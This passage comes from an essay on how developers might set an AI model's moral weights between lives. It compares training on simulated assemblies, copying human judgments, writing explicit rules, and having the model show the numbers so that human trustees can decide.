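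The results show that fairly simple training can change a small model's choices, including some that were not in the training data. They don't include the retrained model's exchange rates between lives, its discount rates, or how steeply its choices vary with the number of people affected. So the model might now give equal weight to people in every country, or it might have kept its old exchange rates while changing its views on taxes.

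The assembly was also only as representative as the language models that played its members. If those models underestimate how much people care about the number affected, the trained model will learn the same error. Members of a real assembly can change their minds after hearing evidence, but a simulation can only predict what they would conclude.

Even a real assembly's vote shares would be a flawed training target, because they measure how many people prefer an outcome, not how much better they think it is. Suppose every citizen values all lives equally, and 2% of answers are slips. Then 98% of answers would favour saving 1,000 people over 10, and the same share would favour saving 1,000 over 999. A model trained on these shares would learn that saving more lives is better, but not how much better. The assembly would also have to consider questions that reveal a trade-off, such as how many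 people a programme must save to justify twice the cost.

### Copying human judgments

A developer could have the model copy the judgments people ordinarily make. The developer would then not have to choose between Taurek and Parfit, and the public could recognise the model's morality as its own. But people often would not defend their answers to isolated cases. In the charity study by Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues, many students seem to have dropped such answers once they saw the treatments side by side. Copying people's ordinary judgments would preserve answers like these.

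Combining answers from different settings can override a preference that everyone shares. *Accounting for Context* (2026) shows that many of the methods it examines for combining moral preferences violate the weak Pareto principle, which requires the combined ranking to put x above y whenever everyone does. The paper compares this to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds in every group reverses in the pooled data.

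An invented survey about two rescue programmes shows how such a reversal could happen.

| | Approval of the larger programme | Approval of the smaller programme |
|---|---|---|
| Shown side by side | 90% of 100 people | 80% of 900 people |
| Shown alone | 50% of 900 people | 45% of 100 people |
| All answers pooled | 54% | 76.5% |

The larger programme gets more approval in both settings, but much less in the pooled data, because most people saw it alone, when approval of everything was lower. Training a model on the pooled answers would teach it to prefer the smaller programme.

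Copying the answers people give after reflection or comparison avoids some of these problems. People then seem to pay more attention to totals, and they are more likely to notice when two of their answers conflict.

Whoever designs the comparison can steer the result. People judge the same wars differently when they read deaths per day instead of total deaths, and their answers don't show which figure is the fair one. A prompt to consider future generations may correct an oversight or push the respondent toward a conclusion. The new Model Spec allows a model to raise points that a user might care about on reflection, but it warns against treating a prediction of the user's eventual view as a decision the user has already made. A developer who trains a model on predictions of what people would conclude on reflection comes close to treating those predictions as everyone's actual decisions.

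### Writing a rule or showing the numbers

A written rule is easier to inspect. A developer could instruct a model to give every person equal weight when the harms are alike, regardless of nationality or date. The rule would keep the model's decisions consistent however someone grouped them, and outsiders could test whether the model followed it.

However, every simple rule gives answers that many people reject. Equal weight without exceptions can let enough headaches outweigh a death or send a whole budget to a one-in-a-billion gamble. Each exception brings back a threshold, and thresholds cause problems for an agent that makes many decisions. If the exceptions are vague enough to avoid those problems, the hard cases still depend on the model's own judgment.

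A model may also fail to follow the rule. *SpecEval* (2025) notes that significant gaps remain between developers' specifications and their models' behaviour, and cites an April 2025 update to GPT-4o as an example. In the harvest game, four extra lines about the tractor weakened the effect of a moral instruction on some models. Developers can reduce such failures with testing and further training, so this objection is less basic than the disagreement over what the rule should say.

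The remaining option is to have the model show the numbers and let people weigh them. For each programme, the model would state how many people benefit, what they would otherwise suffer, when the benefit arrives and how likely it is, what the programme costs, and whether the decision can be reversed. This fits OpenAI's emphasis on human agency and doesn't require a developer to settle unresolved philosophical questions. It also lets people compare programmes side by side, which separate appeals rarely do.

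The main weakness of this option is that people can't weigh every decision of an agent that makes thousands a day. Inconsistent weights also do the most damage in the agents that make the most decisions. When people do weigh a decision, they may choose differently if the model reports the share of a camp's need that a plane would meet rather than the number of people it would help.

A relief fund could handle the volume of applications by setting the weights in advance. Its trustees would look at a few dozen comparisons with the numbers laid out, decide how much an extra person or a later year should count, and have the agent apply those weights to routine applications. The agent would bring them cases the weights were not made for, such as a tiny chance of an enormous benefit, or a grave harm to one person set against small benefits to many. The trustees would then be writing a rule themselves,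 and would still have to decide how small a chance is too small and which harms are grave enough for the agent to stop and ask.
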